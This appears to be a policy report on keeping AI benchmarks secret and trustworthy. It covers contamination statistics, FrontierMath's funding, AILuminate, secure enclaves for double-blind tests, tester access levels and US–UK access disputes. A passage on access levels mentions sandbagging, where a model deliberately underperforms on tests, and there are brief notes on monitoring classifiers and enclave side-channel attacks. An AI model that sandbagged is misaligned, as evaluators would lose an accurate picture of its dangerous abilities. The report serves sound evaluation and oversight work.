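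A custodian can also rewrite the questions and see whether scores fall. This works only with a control, because rewriting can make a question harder. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found that models with no special exposure scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased questions from a test called HellaSwag. *CleanScore* (2026) provides a control by rewriting each public question twice and doing the same to a bank of never-published questions. If scores fall equally on both sets, the rewriting caused the drop. The method still misses a model that has learned the substance of a question, since such a model will do equally well on every version. Xiao and Cheng also warn that a determined developer can evade all existing detection methods.

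If the questions are new, testers don't need to detect whether a model has already seen them. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes building a new private test from the scientific papers of each six-month period. Models have to put passages in order, fill gaps and predict what comes next. A program can write thousands of these questions, but a question about why a particular virus culture failed is harder to automate and takes a virologist's time to write.

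Some tests have no answer key to leak. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a test of 68 mathematical problems, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to submit a complete proof or disproof, which a computer checks. Once somebody publishes a solution, the problem is no use for testing later models. Cyber testers could do something similar with undiscovered flaws in real software, but biology testers usually need an expert's answer or a laboratory.

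Rotation means retiring questions that have leaked or become too easy and replacing them from a reserve. This makes scores harder to compare over time. If the new questions are harder, a model may appear to have got worse. Test designers handle this by keeping some questions in both versions, but those shared questions have then been exposed the longest.

The remaining defence is the held-out test set. The Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping questions, answers or both private. It also warns that testers can spoil a test less obviously if they adjust their instructions to get the best out of a model on the same questions they report, because this fits their method to those questions. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

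For a test of 400 questions, that leaves only 80 to 120 for scoring. If ten institutes share the test and each makes its own split, every question will probably end up in at least one institute's tuning set. The custodian should make one split for all of them and release the scoring questions to a tester only after it has fixed its method.

### Comparing public and hidden scores

A custodian who has published half of a test can check for contamination by comparing a model's scores on the two halves. Suppose a model gets 90% on 400 public questions and 78% on 400 hidden ones. The standard error of the 12-point gap is the square root of (0.90 × 0.10 / 400) + (0.78 × 0.22 / 400), or about 2.6 points. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 12 ± 1.96 × 2.6, or about 7 to 17 points. If the halves are equally hard, this is good evidence of contamination.

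With 50 hidden questions, the same scores give an interval from about 0 to 24, which settles little.

| Hidden questions | Gap | 95% interval, with 400 public questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 points | 0 to 24 |
| 100 | 12 points | 3 to 21 |
| 400 | 12 points | 7 to 17 |
| 1,000 | 12 points | 8 to 16 |

Publishing more questions would hardly narrow the interval in the first row. Even with a million public questions, it would be about 23 points wide, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 50 hidden ones. Anyone funding a shared test should therefore spend the extra money on hidden questions.

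Whether the halves are equally hard matters as much as the sample size. The best way to make them equally hard is to write all the questions together and split them at random. Otherwise, the custodian needs to estimate the difference in difficulty with a reference model that cannot have seen the test. If that model scored 60% on the 400 public questions and 55% on the 400 hidden ones, then 5 of the 12 points probably reflect difficulty. The remaining 7 points have an interval from about −1.5 to 15.5 if all four scores are treated as independent, so evidence that looked good before the adjustment is now inconclusive. Using several reference models would help.

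Early comparisons often found large differences in scores. Truong and colleagues recall a test in which GPT-4 solved all ten older programming-contest problems but none of ten recent ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of 20 models in which some scored up to 16 points higher on public questions than on unpublished counterparts, though differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

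Newer comparisons have mostly found small gaps between results on public and private questions. *GIM* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, scored 47 model configurations on 615 public and 205 private questions. The median difference in estimated ability was equivalent to about three percentage points for a model that gets half the questions right, and no model did systematically better on the public questions.

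*AusClinBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of Australian clinical policy, found a gap in the opposite direction. Its 28 models averaged 68.3% on 30 public questions and 72.0% on 112 hidden ones, and only seven did better on the public questions. The benchmark's makers say that this is not a test of contamination. They had not planted a marker string or published a hash, a short fingerprint of the hidden file that would let them prove later that they had not changed it. The result is still useful as a baseline. The project dates only from July 2026, so the models had little chance to train on the public questions, and the gap of about four points probably reflects difficulty or luck. If a future model scores four points higher on the public questions, the benchmark's makers should suspect that training on those questions added about eight points. Any custodian can record such a baseline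 on the day a test comes out.

Xiao and Cheng's study is larger but covers older models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. They compared 47 models' answers to 3,691 questions in their original wording and in paraphrase, and no model moved more than three places in the ranking. After correcting for difficulty, they found a median contamination effect of zero and one extreme case, a Qwen model that gained 16 points on a set of school arithmetic problems. To check their method, they applied it to models that researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, and those models gained about 19 points on average.

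They conclude that contamination inflates scores but rarely changes which model comes first. A correct ranking may be enough for someone choosing between chatbots, but a government testing for dangerous capabilities usually compares a score with a fixed threshold, such as the average for human experts. If leaked questions raise every model's score by eight points, the ranking will still be correct, but several models may pass the threshold only because of the leak.

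A small gap between the two halves is also weaker evidence of a clean test than it seems. In the experiment with the 500 puzzle variants, scores on the copied half rose by 13 to 17 points, but the gap was only 3 to 6 points because the benefit spread to puzzles the models had never seen. A custodian with 400 questions in each half could easily miss a gap that small. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest adding a control test from the same field by a different maker. If a model improves sharply on one test and not on the other, it has probably learned the style of the first test more than the skill. However, their own controls were imperfect. On one, Olmo 3 scored close to chance with or without the extra training.

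### AILuminate: public practice, private exam

AILuminate, the safety benchmark from MLCommons, has a hidden set of prompts large enough to avoid most of these statistical problems. The benchmark covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. For each language, MLCommons has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private prompts for the official test. It offers the safety test in English, French and Chinese. It also has a separate English test of how models handle attempts to get around their safeguards.

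According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons then split the pool into the practice and official sets. The two sets should therefore be about equally hard. In an official test, MLCommons sends the hidden prompts to the model, and a group of specialised models judges which replies break the rules. These judging models are also private, so a developer can't simply train its own model to pass their checks.

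The prompt sets are large enough to detect small differences. If a model broke the rules on 2% of the practice prompts and 4% of the official ones, the 2-point gap would have an interval of about 1.6 to 2.4 points. The true interval is probably somewhat wider because many of the prompts resemble each other. A custodian could be fairly confident that the developer had trained on the practice set.

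Developers get some feedback from the secret part. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes an online practice test that uses the private judges and a random subset of about half the full prompt set. Developers cannot publish the results under the MLCommons name, but they can use them internally. If they can repeat the practice test often enough, they may learn which responses the judges score well without seeing how the judges work. If the subset includes official prompts, the developers' servers also receive those.

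MLCommons expects its AILuminate test to degrade, according to *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026), even though the test scored well for longevity. BenchRisk, an independent framework for judging benchmarks, gave it 75 out of 100, against a median of 5 among 26 benchmarks. To maintain the test, MLCommons is building a system during 2026 that will track how well each prompt separates better models from worse ones, retire weak prompts and replace them from a reserve. After each change, the system will check that every hazard still has enough prompts.

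Contractors wrote the first prompts, but under the same plan MLCommons wants staff, authenticated members of the public and volunteers from its member organisations to write them as well. This should make the language of the prompts more natural and reflect more cultures. However, more people will know some of the secret prompts, and a volunteer who works for a developer would have a conflict of interest. The simplest precaution is to keep each author's prompts out of any official test of their employer's models.

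MLCommons also needs developers' cooperation, because sending thousands of harmful prompts from an ordinary account would trigger their abuse detectors. Developers have agreed to let its test traffic through, but they then know which account belongs to the tester and receive every official prompt. In August 2026 MLCommons joined a Google DeepMind pilot that aims to hide the prompts from the developer by technical means. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the pilot.

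### FrontierMath: a test whose funder had the answers

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. Some weeks later it emerged that OpenAI, whose models the test would measure, had paid for it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the problems and solutions except for a planned set of 50, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement.

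Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu acknowledged in a discussion of the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI's agreement not to train on the problems was verbal. A verbal promise from a company with a large stake in the result is a poor safeguard, even if the company keeps it.

FrontierMath scores give no clear sign that OpenAI's access to part of the test contaminated its results. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, on the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the 53 others. The 10-point gap has an interval from about −5 to 25, so it is compatible with no contamination or a great deal. On Tier 4, the hardest set, the model solved 7 of the 28 problems OpenAI had and 11 of the 20 it did not, which is the reverse of what contamination would produce. Epoch reports that neither difference is statistically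 significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen.

These sets are too small to show whether OpenAI did anything wrong. The main set was also poorly protected, because OpenAI had the statements of all 290 problems and lacked only 53 solutions. Withholding answers protects a test only while the developer can't produce them, and a company with strong models and good mathematicians can work out many of the missing solutions.

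Even when a problem is kept secret, published work can make it easier to solve. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the paper.

Errors in FrontierMath's own problems did more serious damage to its scores. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, Epoch released a second version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. The current version has 338 problems, of which 12 are public, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the rest.

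Ownership also limits who can run the test. Under the terms Epoch published, it may test any company's models on the commissioned problems but may not share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. A government institute that wanted to run FrontierMath on its own computers would have needed the consent of a company it might be testing. Epoch says it approached several potential funders before reaching the deal with OpenAI. A public funder could have paid for the same problems and let any qualified institute use them.

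### Choosing a custodian and finding the errors

A data commons for testing needs a custodian that all its members trust to withhold test questions, even harmless ones, from every developer, including the members' own. A ministry that also promotes its country's AI companies is a doubtful choice, as is a company that sells models or an organisation that gets most of its income from one. The funding agreement should be public from the first day and should let the custodian admit testers without the funder's approval.

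A government may prefer to keep its own secret test, which can be very useful to it. CAISI used some non-public tests when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. DeepSeek's own figures put the model level with American models released about two months earlier, but CAISI's results put it level with GPT-5, released about eight months earlier, according to NIST. Contamination of the public tests may explain part of the difference, or the two sides may have measured different skills. Another government can't find out which unless someone it trusts can inspect CAISI's questions.

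A government that keeps its test secret also can't find out whether the questions are any good. If 42% of FrontierMath's problems had errors after expert mathematicians wrote and vetted them, a ministry's secret biology test may well have errors too. A wrong answer key can make a dangerous model look harmless, and the people best placed to notice the mistake are often outside the government that wrote the test.

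Publishing a test doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it for errors, though. SWE-bench Verified became public in August 2024. About a year and a half later, OpenAI reported an audit of 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or at least 16% of the whole set, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Errors in FrontierMath, which was almost entirely secret, lasted about as long. Deliberate audits corrected both tests, and a custodian can pay for an audit without publishing anything.

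Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's content private and making its design public, as the owner of the SAT, an American college admissions test, does. The owner hides the current questions but publishes what they are meant to measure and how well scores predict university grades. ISED gives similar advice for private datasets. To find errors in the questions, the custodian could invite two or three foreign specialists to work through a random sample of the hidden questions each year and publish the error rate they find. The custodian should publish each retired question with its answer, unless the content is hazardous.

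Auditing a test set with AI is now a cheap first step, but sending a secret test to a company's model gives that company the questions. Running an open-weight model on the custodian's own computers avoids this, though it may find fewer mistakes.

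## Letting others run a test without giving them the data

A custodian who tests a closed model over the internet reveals the test questions to the developer. To keep them secret, the custodian would need the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), which developers have strong reasons not to hand over. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, a 2025 position paper, puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars. Someone with a copy of the weights could run the model for free or strip out its safeguards. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside tester who has received a frontier model's weights just to keep a test secret.

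There are four ways to run the test anyway.

| Arrangement | Who can see the questions | Who can see the weights | Largest model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian queries the model remotely | Custodian and developer | Developer | Any | Usage fees |
| Developer runs the test on its own premises | Custodian and developer | Developer | Any | Staff time, and new questions if the old ones leak |
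| Both bring their parts to a secure research environment | Custodian and host | Developer and host | Whatever the host's computers can run | Secure computers and vetted staff |
| Both load encrypted parts into a secure enclave | Custodian | Developer | One that fits on a single chip, in the pilots so far | Engineering, legal work and code review |

### Remote queries and tests on the developer's premises

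With remote queries, the custodian sends each question to the model and marks the replies itself, so it never has to share the answer key. The developer still receives the questions, and the usual protection is a contract that bars it from logging them. Isaac and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, say such measures "have long kept external test prompts confidential". A custodian cannot directly check this, and even an honest developer might leave a log switched on and later train on what it recorded.

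The custodian also has to trust that the replies come from the right model, since the developer could send the custodian's queries to a more cautious version. The developer takes a smaller risk. A tester who receives the model's word probabilities as well as its replies can work out details of its internal design, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

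If the developer runs the test itself, the custodian normally hands over the questions and the key. This suits long tests of agents, because the developer already has the computers. But the custodian has to trust the developer to keep the questions out of training, get the model's best performance and report every run, not just the one with the most convenient score.

A custodian can reduce these risks by sending its own staff with the questions and keeping the key on its own premises. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries that protect the developer during these visits, including escorts, personnel checks and accounts that expire automatically. None of them stops the developer's machines from recording the questions as the model processes them. Both arrangements are therefore best for tests the custodian plans to retire soon.

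### Secure research environments

Health researchers have long worked with records they are not allowed to take away. The records stay on locked-down computers, approved researchers send in their code, and staff check the results before releasing them. Bloomfield and colleagues say that OpenSAFELY in England and an American collection of COVID-19 records show that this approach works at scale, though not yet for large AI training runs.

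In a model test, the developer has to bring in the model as well, so the host could see both sides' secrets, and both must trust its staff and security. They also need someone to read the results before release, because a model's reply may repeat a dangerous question.

Some developers will accept these terms from their own government. By August 2025, Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, was running OpenAI's o-series reasoning models on the Venado supercomputer, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025). Venado is on a classified network and was then the world's 19th-fastest supercomputer. The laboratory wanted the models for research, but it could in principle test them there too. Most members of the Network could not offer a developer anything comparable.

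### The nuclear classifier

The NNSA, part of the Department of Energy, has also tested models in a secure environment and turned some of its findings into something a company could use. It began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether the model would help someone develop a nuclear weapon. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

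After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. The agency could not simply share its classified knowledge, so it wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could receive. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or benign.

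Anthropic, in turn, did not want to show the government its users' conversations, so it generated artificial prompts to check the classifier. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the NNSA confirmed which ones were harmful. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labelled 96.2% correctly overall.

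These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, since missing 5.2% of the harmful ones produced errors on 3.8% of the whole set. If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were benign. The classifier raised no false alarms on those, but its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%, and even 1% could matter a great deal in real use, where harmful conversations are rare. The classifier did flag some harmless conversations about Middle East news. Anthropic says that a second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic and the NNSA also refined the classifier over several rounds of testing, so the scores may overstate its accuracy if they used the same prompts throughout.

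Anthropic deployed the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic and planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI companies. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes a programme on nuclear risks that aims to develop common evaluations and safeguards. Anthropic's announcement names no foreign government among the recipients.

A foreign institute could still use the list, for example to monitor an open-weight model that its own government runs. But the classifier can only recognise what a conversation is about. Judging whether the model's advice would work requires the secret knowledge, so an institute that received the list would still depend on the NNSA for the dangerous-capability evaluation. Other states could use the same method for other secrets, provided they check whether an attacker could infer the secret knowledge from the list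 or from repeated use of the classifier.

### How a secure enclave works

If both sides are unwilling to trust any host, they can use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip makes a new key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. In a step called attestation, the chip also signs a fingerprint, or hash, of the software it has loaded. If anyone changes a line of the software, the fingerprint changes, and both sides can refuse to send their data.

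Trask and colleagues describe a test in an enclave roughly as follows:

1. One side rents the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
2. Each side asks for the signed fingerprint and compares it with that of the software they agreed to use.
3. The developer uploads its encrypted weights and the custodian its encrypted questions, along with the code for running the model and the test. Each can also supply a fake version of its secret, so that the other can write code that fits.
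4. Each side reads and approves the other's code.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the two sides have chosen, and shuts down.

Code that the custodian has not read could copy the test questions and send them out, but a developer may regard the code that runs its model as a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting the developer black out some lines, as long as an automatic check shows that the hidden lines use only functions from an approved list. These functions do ordinary calculations and cannot send data anywhere.

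The two sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that it won't conspire with the company that runs the computer. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites several successful attacks on enclaves, including "side-channel" attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as how long a calculation takes.

Schnabl and colleagues' design adds a public log. After each test, the enclave posts a signed record that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the code. If the developer also runs its public service inside enclaves, users can check that the model answering them is the one that was tested. A regulator could use this to catch a company that had one model tested and released another.

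The prototype was slow because it ran on ordinary processors. Testing a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments). Without the enclave, the same work cost $2.61 on ordinary processors and $0.12 on a graphics chip, so the prototype cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip.

This hardly matters for a short test. If a model wrote 500 tokens in reply to each of 300 questions, the prototype would need about 23 hours and $9. But a test in which agents produced 100 million tokens would take a single machine about 21 months.

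Compression is a bigger worry for safety testing. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on a graphics chip, though the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. A custodian who tests a compressed copy may therefore underestimate how dangerous the full model is.

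Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, which removes most of the delay. Trask and colleagues put the loss of speed below 5%, citing Nvidia, which makes the chips. Companies have also begun to sell access to language models in enclaves, so a government may eventually be able to rent much of what it needs. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, a 2026 paper on public grants, describes a Microsoft service that lets anyone verify which versions of the model, software and standing instructions its operator has approved.

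### The OpenMined pilots

OpenMined, an American non-profit, makes PySyft, the open-source software that handled the uploads and approvals in the best-known pilots. OpenMined started with social media. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 project in which outside researchers studied the effects of the video site Dailymotion's algorithms without seeing the viewing data they analysed.

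In 2024, OpenMined tried an enclave with AISI and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the partners used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of their real secrets. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that was spent moving the data, running the test and returning the results. People's time was already a bigger constraint than computing time, and a real test would need far more review than five rows did.

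The pilot that MLCommons joined in August 2026 protected prompts and model weights that were actually confidential. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. Google could not see the prompts or the replies, and the testers could not see the weights, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

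However, the testers still had to trust Google a good deal. Google owned the model and the cloud that hosted the enclave, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary and would have taken too much engineering to replace, so AVERI accepted that outsiders could not inspect all of it. Outsiders also could not rebuild an exact copy of the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint. Trask and colleagues, half of whom work at Google, disclose all of these weaknesses. There is no sign that Google looked at the prompts, but a government that distrusted Google would have reason to want the next test run on another company's cloud.

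The other limit is model size. Flash Lite is one of Google's smaller models, and the enclave used a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, that holds at most 80 billion parameters. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 13 of these chips, and Trask and colleagues leave linking enclaves across many chips to future work. Linking them also creates new ways for information to leak, since the timing of messages between chips might reveal something about the model's design.

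This makes enclaves a sensible use of public money, because a single tester has little reason to solve the problem for everyone. Private funding came first. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $10,943,400 over two years for OpenMined's work on testing frontier models in enclaves, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation*. CAISI has since signed a research agreement with OpenMined, announced in NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The agreement covers tests in which the data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential, including for national security.

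### Attribution-based control

An enclave lets a data owner control one calculation. A more ambitious proposal would let owners keep control of their data after a model has learned from it. Training currently mixes everyone's data together, so a hospital that contributes its records can't later withdraw them or tell which of the model's answers depend on them.

*Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), an essay from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, sets two conditions for what it calls attribution-based control. Data owners must be able to control which of a model's predictions their data support, and users must be able to control which sources contribute to the predictions they receive.

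One way to do this is to train a separate component of the model on each owner's data, which the owner can disconnect. Another is to leave the data in a database that the model consults when it answers. Enclaves and encryption would keep each owner's data private, and owners could charge every time their data helped produce an answer. This would address guywj's complaint that data owners lose their leverage once training ends.

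Nobody had built a complete system when IFP published the essay in September 2025. IFP says each part has already worked at scale, and it wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to put them together. Under its proposal, the National Science Foundation would subsidise early users and NIST would write international standards. IFP's evidence includes two models that consult databases and match GPT-3 with 25 to 50 times fewer parameters. But GPT-3 dates from 2020, and it is far from clear that a frontier model divided this way would perform as well as an ordinary one.

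The idea is mainly useful for training data, because the custodian of a secret test doesn't want any model's predictions to draw on it. But it could help testers indirectly. If one component held all the virology data, a tester could disconnect it, repeat a biology test and see how far the score fell. Maiwald and colleagues had to train separate models from scratch to make that comparison. A small drop would not show that the virology data were harmless, because the rest of the model might have learned the same facts from textbooks.

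### A British test, an American model and a Kenyan institute

Suppose a British custodian holds 300 secret virology questions, and many Kenyans use a closed model from an American company. Kenya's testing institute wants to find out whether the model answers questions about growing viruses better than an expert does. The custodian could query the model remotely and send the institute the score, but the institute would then have to trust the custodian about the questions, the marking and the result.

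With an enclave, they can check much more for themselves. The custodian first gives them the fingerprint of the test file, and all three parties approve the program that will run the test. A vetted Kenyan virologist then goes to London and checks 30 randomly chosen questions and their answers. If all 30 are sound, the institute can be 95% confident that no more than 27 of the 300 are faulty. One visitor who has seen 30 questions is a much smaller leak risk than another full copy of the test.

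The parties rent an enclave from a cloud company with no stake in the model. Before the run, a Kenyan engineer uses an ordinary laptop to confirm that the enclave's signed fingerprint matches the approved software. If the model gets 195 questions right, the institute receives a signed record that this model scored 65% on this test, with a margin of error of about five points. Neither the British nor the Americans could have changed the score without breaking the enclave's security.

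However, if people in London have to mark written answers, as AVERI's staff marked Gemini's, the enclave's record can be used to verify the answers but not the marks. The parties could have a second model mark the answers inside the enclave, or ask the Kenyan virologist to mark a sample without seeing the British marks.

The model in the enclave may also differ from the one Kenyans use. To measure what the model can do, the company should supply a version with its safeguards off. If it removed them by further training, the two versions will have different fingerprints, and the company would have to vouch that one was made from the other. If the approved program draws out less than the model can do, everyone will receive an authentic record of a misleadingly low score.

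If the model is too large for one chip, the parties will probably have to fall back on remote queries under a no-logging contract. The Kenyan virologist can still check the sample of questions, then sit beside the British testers, watch the replies arrive and mark some of them independently. The institute would have to trust the company about which model was answering, and the custodian would have to trust the company not to keep the questions. But this arrangement needs no new technology and would cost little more than a flight and a security check, which the custodian's funder could pay for.

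## Getting the model: which governments and laboratories can test

A Kenyan institute that borrows 300 British virology questions can use them properly on a closed American model only if the model's developer cooperates. If the developer refuses, the institute can still buy an ordinary account and send the questions, but the model's safeguards might block 240 of them. If the model answers 40 of the other 60 correctly, its score without safeguards could be anything from 13%, if it would get all the blocked questions wrong, to 93%, if it would get them all right.

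A good test set is of little use to a government that can't get a suitable version of the model. The developer of a closed model decides who gets such a version, unless a law or the developer's own government overrules it.

### What each level of access lets a tester conclude

Charnock and colleagues divide outside access into three levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level combines what testers may do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

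| Level | What the tester can do | What the developer explains | Time | What the test can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black-box") | Send queries, read the model's reasoning, switch filters off, use a version without refusal training | Topics left out of training, standing instructions, safeguards | At least 20 business days | Basic assurance; finds obvious dangers |
| AL2 ("grey-box") | Also train the model further and see the probability it gives each word | Also how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | A more reliable estimate of the most the model can do |
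| AL3 ("white-box") | Also read and change the model's internal calculations | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | The most accurate estimate, including signs that the model is hiding an ability |

With AL1, testers can prove danger more easily than safety. Getting working instructions for something harmful proves that the model can give them, but a tester who gets none may have asked badly or too few times. Suppose a model gives dangerous help once in every 10,000 requests of a certain kind. A tester who sends 1,000 such requests has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, but if the public later sends a million, it will happen about 100 times.

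At AL2, the tester can sometimes estimate such a small chance directly, because the word probabilities show how close the model came to giving the answer. Further training can also help reveal what a model knows. If training on a few hundred harmless laboratory questions raises a model's virology score from 30% to 60%, it probably brought out knowledge the model already had, since a few hundred questions can't teach much virology.

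AL3 is mainly useful against sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A tester who sees only the model's answers may be unable to tell sandbagging from a lack of ability. Researchers have had their best results with white-box methods on open-weight models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside tester who had tried these methods on a closed model.

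Testers have often had less time with models than AL1 calls for. AISI and Apollo Research, another British tester, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most tests. Testers have had better access to safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, along with details of known weaknesses.

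Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, since testers can do most of the work through a controlled connection without holding the weights. Companies reasonably object that a tester who retrains a model may produce a method for defeating its safeguards, which could leak. They also object that a month of testing may delay a release, or produce results for a version the developer has since changed. The levels are the paper's own reading of the EU code, and the paper relies on what companies have made public. Still, it would be sensible for a funder to ask for AL2 whenever a tester plans to claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

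### CAISI and the American developers

The US government has the widest access to American models, most of which developers have given voluntarily. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic were already cooperating with it, bringing the total to five developers. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

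Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Classified settings matter most for nuclear and similar tests, where the people who know the right answers are not allowed to discuss them anywhere else.

CAISI's director, Chris Fall, justified the agreements by saying that independent measurement is essential to understanding what frontier AI means for national security. NIST adds that the agreements will help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". This aim is legitimate, but it gives foreigners another reason to want a second opinion on CAISI's verdicts about their models.

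The agreements were a change of direction for the Trump administration, which had earlier scrapped security reviews of AI as too burdensome. Cybersecurity Dive traces the change to Anthropic's announcement that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding serious software flaws. The same report says the administration was considering mandatory reviews of all new models, and nobody outside knew what standards CAISI would apply.

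The next step, a framework for testing whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks, was also voluntary for developers. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an executive order called for the framework on 2 June and that officials had finished it by early August. By then the threat was less theoretical, because AI agents had broken into real companies a few weeks earlier.

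### The dispute over AISI's access

AISI had relied on the same kind of goodwill since 2023, but temporarily lost access in September 2026. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic announced that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad.

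On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic declined to submit a model to AISI.

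A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared models with partners. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". Henry de Zoete, the director of Britain's AISI, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Britain wants early access because AISI's job is to find out what the most advanced models can do and how people might misuse them.

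The American concern about security has some merit. A model that is unusually good at finding software flaws may find them in American government systems, and officials would want to fix those flaws before more people can use it. Each additional organisation with early access also adds some risk of a leak. But these concerns support only a short delay in sharing a model, and only before its release. After release, withholding a special version from AISI protects very little, because criminals in London can already buy the ordinary version.

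AISI can also buy the ordinary version, but its safeguards are on, and usage limits may prevent a tester from running enough trials. AISI could not buy even the ordinary version of Mythos 5.1 without help from an American organisation. The official's other reason, that the companies are American, makes access depend on nationality. If access were based on hazard, it would depend on whether AISI could keep the models secure.

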